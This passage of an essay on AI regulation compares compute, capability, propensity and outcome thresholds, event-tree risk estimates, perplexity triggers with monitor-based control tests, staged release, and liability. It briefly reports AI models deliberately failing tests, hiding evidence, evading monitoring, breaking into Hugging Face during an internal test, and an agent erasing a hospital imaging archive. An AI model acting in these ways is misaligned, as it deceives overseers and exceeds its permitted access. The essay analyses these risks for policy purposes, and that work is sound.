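The countermeasure is to require companies to monitor as well as report, and to penalise them for what they should have known. Outsiders help too, as when researchers found the posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. Placing the burden of proof on the developer goes further, because a company that hasn't looked then has no evidence to offer. But the developer still controls the evidence. It can run ten studies and base its safety case on the three that went well, unless it has to register them all in advance.

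### Which kind is hardest to game?

A compute threshold is the hardest kind of trigger to cheat. A model can do very little to game it, because its behavior doesn't change how many operations the chips performed. Large developers would also struggle to hide a training run that needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of employees. But the threshold is one of the easier kinds to avoid legally, mostly by shifting compute from training to inference or by modifying other companies' models.

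Both developers and models can game capability thresholds, mostly by making the model look weaker than it is. A model can deliberately fail a task, but it can't break into a hardened browser unless it has the ability. A high score on a realistic task is therefore very hard to fake, and regulators can trust a test that finds a dangerous capability much more than one that doesn't. Propensity tests lack this advantage, because a model may behave well in the test for the wrong reasons, or badly because the instructions were unclear. They are probably the easiest for both developers and models to game.

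How an outcome criterion can be gamed depends on whether someone applies it before or after a disaster. Afterward, a developer can argue about the cause and the size of the harm, but if 60 patients have died, it can't conceal the deaths, and the families will have lawyers and their own records. At that stage, a model can do little to interfere except hide or destroy evidence. Before a disaster, applying the criterion requires a forecast, and the developer usually supplies the figures. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophic loss at one in 10,000 a year, when the true chance is one in 100, would still have a 99 percent chance of getting through the first year without a loss to contradict its estimate.

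## Can capability and outcome criteria be combined?

Testers can measure a model's abilities before its release, but people care about those abilities mainly because of the harm they might cause. A rule can combine the two criteria by setting a capability threshold based on a limit on harm, or by using measured capability to decide when a test of control is required. It can also require developers to begin with releases they can undo, or supplement tests before release with penalties and recalls afterwards.

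### Working back from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator start with a risk threshold, map how a model could cause harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability that would push the risk over the risk threshold. In 2024, they found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

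An event tree is one way to do the calculation. It starts with an initiating event and assigns a probability to each later branch. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of reactor accidents, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a hospital cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose also that the attackers could not break in without the model.

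| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try in a year | 20 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's refusals | 10% |
| Chance that the model then gets the group into the hospital's network | *c* |
| Chance that the hospital fails to stop the attack in time | 5% |
| Chance that the attack then kills more than 50 people | 1% |

The yearly risk is about 20 × 0.1 × *c* × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.001 × *c*, which stays within the limit as long as *c* is at most 10 percent. The regulator can therefore require stronger safeguards for any model that breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network in more than 10 percent of attempts. Testers can measure this success rate, and the regulator can explain how it arrived at the threshold.

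However, the 1 percent in the last row is a guess. If the true figure is 10 percent, the capability threshold should be 1 percent instead of 10 percent, which would restrict almost every competent hacking model. If it is 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to 100 percent, and even a model that broke in every time would be acceptable.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limit on the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

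Aviation uses a much stricter limit than the one in this example, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Nobody could check it just by flying, because one aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, which they can measure, for example by running many pumps. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. In the hospital tree, only *c* and perhaps the refusal rate come from tests of the model, and the rest depends on what criminals and hospital staff will do.

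The September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes gaps in AI risk modeling. The most basic is validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models try to predict haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Small changes in the assumptions can also greatly change the results, as in the hospital example.

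Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an AI model with a *c* of 10 percent also raises the hospital's chance of failing to stop the attack from 5 to 50 percent, the risk at the supposedly safe threshold is one in 1,000, ten times the limit.

Most risk models are also static, while attackers and defenders change tactics, sometimes during a single attack. These risk models cover only some routes to harm. For example, the hospital tree leaves out criminals who use the AI model to trick an employee or cut off the power. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk, but a regulator setting a safety threshold needs an upper bound. More detailed trees wouldn't necessarily help, because each new branch adds another poorly supported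 estimate.

These problems support Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They are also a reason to have different assessors estimate different steps, which makes it harder for a company to steer the total estimate towards the result it wants.

An event tree can still be useful when its probability estimates are poor. If keeping good backups cuts the chance of mass deaths from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it reduces the risk as much as making the model ten times less likely to break in. A capability threshold alone would not show this. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still identify the same precaution as the most effective.

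### A capability measure followed by a test of control

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a combination that doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first check would be how well humans can keep track of a model's behaviour. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

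The reason to limit AI is that even a well-intentioned system may be impossible to control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward eight days earlier as a metric for comparing developers' models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each token that might come next:

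perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token in position i. Suppose a model gave the three tokens in "delete old scans" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

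Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it also captures improvements in training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's scores for 13 models to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A regulator tracking only training compute could have missed some of that change.

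But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart. This is because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later training and from teaching models to reason. A perplexity threshold set just beyond GPT-4's score could therefore easily have missed GPT-5.2. He still supports publishing the scores and considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

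Comparing perplexity across companies is also difficult, because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 100-word passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction and tests it on 19 models, so the problem may be fixable. The testing procedure also has to be the same. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) reports that letting models see 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 16 lowered their perplexity by 57 to 62 percent.

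The companies would also need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI used its own code, which rivals presumably can't use unless OpenAI shares it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that skill at predicting text doesn't match neatly with real-world risk, and that the score can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to real systems. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but they matter less if a low score only triggers scrutiny and a separate test of control determines what happens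 next. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) confirms that OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

The larger problem is that OpenAI hasn't specified the test of control. Constantin notes that it also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the present text, since no one can enforce a threshold that has no number.

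A usable combined rule might set a perplexity threshold on a shared, secret text. Once a model scored below it, the developer would have to plant 1,000 harmful actions in records of the model's work, and could continue training only if its monitors caught at least 990. Independent evaluators could run this test. Amodei has proposed embedding them inside AI companies, and Anthropic has started working with some.

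The control test would probably be hard to pass. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes Astra as more capable and better at avoiding monitoring, and OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. A developer may therefore fail the test just as its model becomes most valuable. The rule would then have a real effect, but companies would also be tempted to weaken the test.

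Even a perfect monitor doesn't guarantee control, because people may see a harmful action too late to stop it. And the small, cheap hospital agent that erased the imaging archive would never have reached the perplexity threshold.

### Reversible steps first

A developer can also gather evidence about outcomes by releasing a model in stages, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Our principles* traces this strategy to the company's nervousness about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now considers that worry misplaced. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers can't predict every problem from theory and must also test systems in the real world.

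If a developer orders the stages by how easily it can undo them, it can learn from mistakes while it still has the option of going back:

| Stage | What the developer can undo | What it can learn | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Most effects, if they stay inside the company | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Misuse by hostile outsiders |
| Limited access | Access, but not what customers have already done | Faults in unfamiliar workplaces | Misuse by people it didn't admit |
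| General access | Access, at a growing cost to people who depend on it | Rare faults and real attempts at misuse | What the model does without the developer's safeguards |
| Release of weights | Almost nothing | What people do with unrestricted copies | Whatever nobody reports |

Later stages reveal rarer faults because more people use the model. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks. If 2,000 employees each give it 20 tasks a day, they have about a 70 percent chance of seeing the fault within 30 days. If 50,000 outside customers then each give it 10 tasks a day, they can expect to see it about 15 times in the next 30 days.

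The scheme fails if harm takes longer to appear than the stages last combined. Suppose the model occasionally corrupts a medical record, and doctors notice only at a check-up 90 days later. With 30-day stages, the developer publishes the weights on day 90, just as the first doctor finds an error. With 60-day stages, the developer would have learned of the error three months before publishing. Some harm takes far longer to appear, such as staff losing the skills they need to work without AI, and well-hidden sabotage might never be discovered.

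The first stage isn't always reversible either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the lesson came after the harm.

Another objection is that experience with current models may not apply to future ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that many current trends in AI behaviour would reverse at high enough levels of capability, perhaps suddenly. If he is right, ten releases without serious problems are weak evidence that the eleventh will be safe. Repeating all the stages for each new model helps, unless the first serious failure is catastrophic.

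Capability tests are most useful at the last stage, when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A developer that has only run the model behind its own filters knows little about what criminals could do with the filters removed. Before publishing, it should therefore test a version without refusals and require stronger evidence of safety than for a stage it could quickly reverse.

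### Tests before release, liability and recall afterwards

No set of tests will find every danger, so a law can also make developers pay for the harm they cause. This gives them a reason to look for dangers that the regulator didn't think of. The regulator also doesn't have to predict every accident, because a court can wait to rule until the facts are available.

Liability works poorly for very large harms because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $200 million would remove the risk.

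| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to everyone | $1 billion | $0 |
| Expected payment by the developer | $20 million | $0 |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $200 million |

Society would gain $800 million on average from the precaution, but the developer would lose $180 million by taking it. Only a company with more than $20 billion to lose would find it worthwhile on these grounds alone. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Raising the damages a court can award doesn't help, because the developer already can't pay, and no court would exist after human extinction.

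The problem is the size of the harm, not its irreversibility. If the hospital agent causes one patient's death, the loss is irreversible, but a developer that expects to pay $10 million for each death still has a good reason to prevent the next one.

A law could require developers to buy insurance for damage beyond their assets. With full cover and accurate pricing, the developer in the example would pay a premium of about $1 billion without the $200 million precaution and very little with it, so it would take the precaution. But the insurer would have to estimate the 1 percent probability, which raises the same difficulties as the event tree, and would need $100 billion available to pay a claim.

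Recall powers limit harm that is still going on. If a faulty medical model causes one death a day and a regulator withdraws it after 100 days, the recall prevents later deaths but not the first 100. A recall comes too late for an attack that does all its damage in an afternoon, and it cannot retrieve copies of published weights. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the model.

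A sensible division is to use liability for harms a developer could pay for, and to require tests and safeguards in advance for harms it couldn't. Koessler and colleagues make a related suggestion, that risk thresholds may be especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable instead.

### What people need to know in advance

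| Combination | What people must know before deployment | What they can find out later | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold derived from a risk threshold | The acceptable risk and the probability of each step leading to harm | Better estimates for the next model | One bad estimate can move the threshold tenfold |
| Capability measure followed by a control test | A comparable score and how often monitors miss harmful actions | How likely a disaster is | Weak models with too much access |
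| Reversible stages first | How to undo each stage and how long harm takes to appear | Many of the model's faults | Hidden harm, or an irreversible first failure |
| Tests with liability and recall | Which harms would exceed the developer's assets | The cause and cost of smaller harms | Harm too large to pay for, or copies nobody can recall |

Staged release requires the least knowledge of the model itself, so it is attractive for systems like the hospital agent. One hospital can try the agent with its deletions delayed, and the developer can pay for ordinary mistakes. A developer about to publish the weights of a model that might help people make a pathogen can't rely on staged release or on paying damages. It would learn about the harm after losing the ability to stop it, and the damages could exceed everything it owns. It needs to test the model's capabilities before release, and someone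 still has to decide how much risk to accept using very uncertain estimates.
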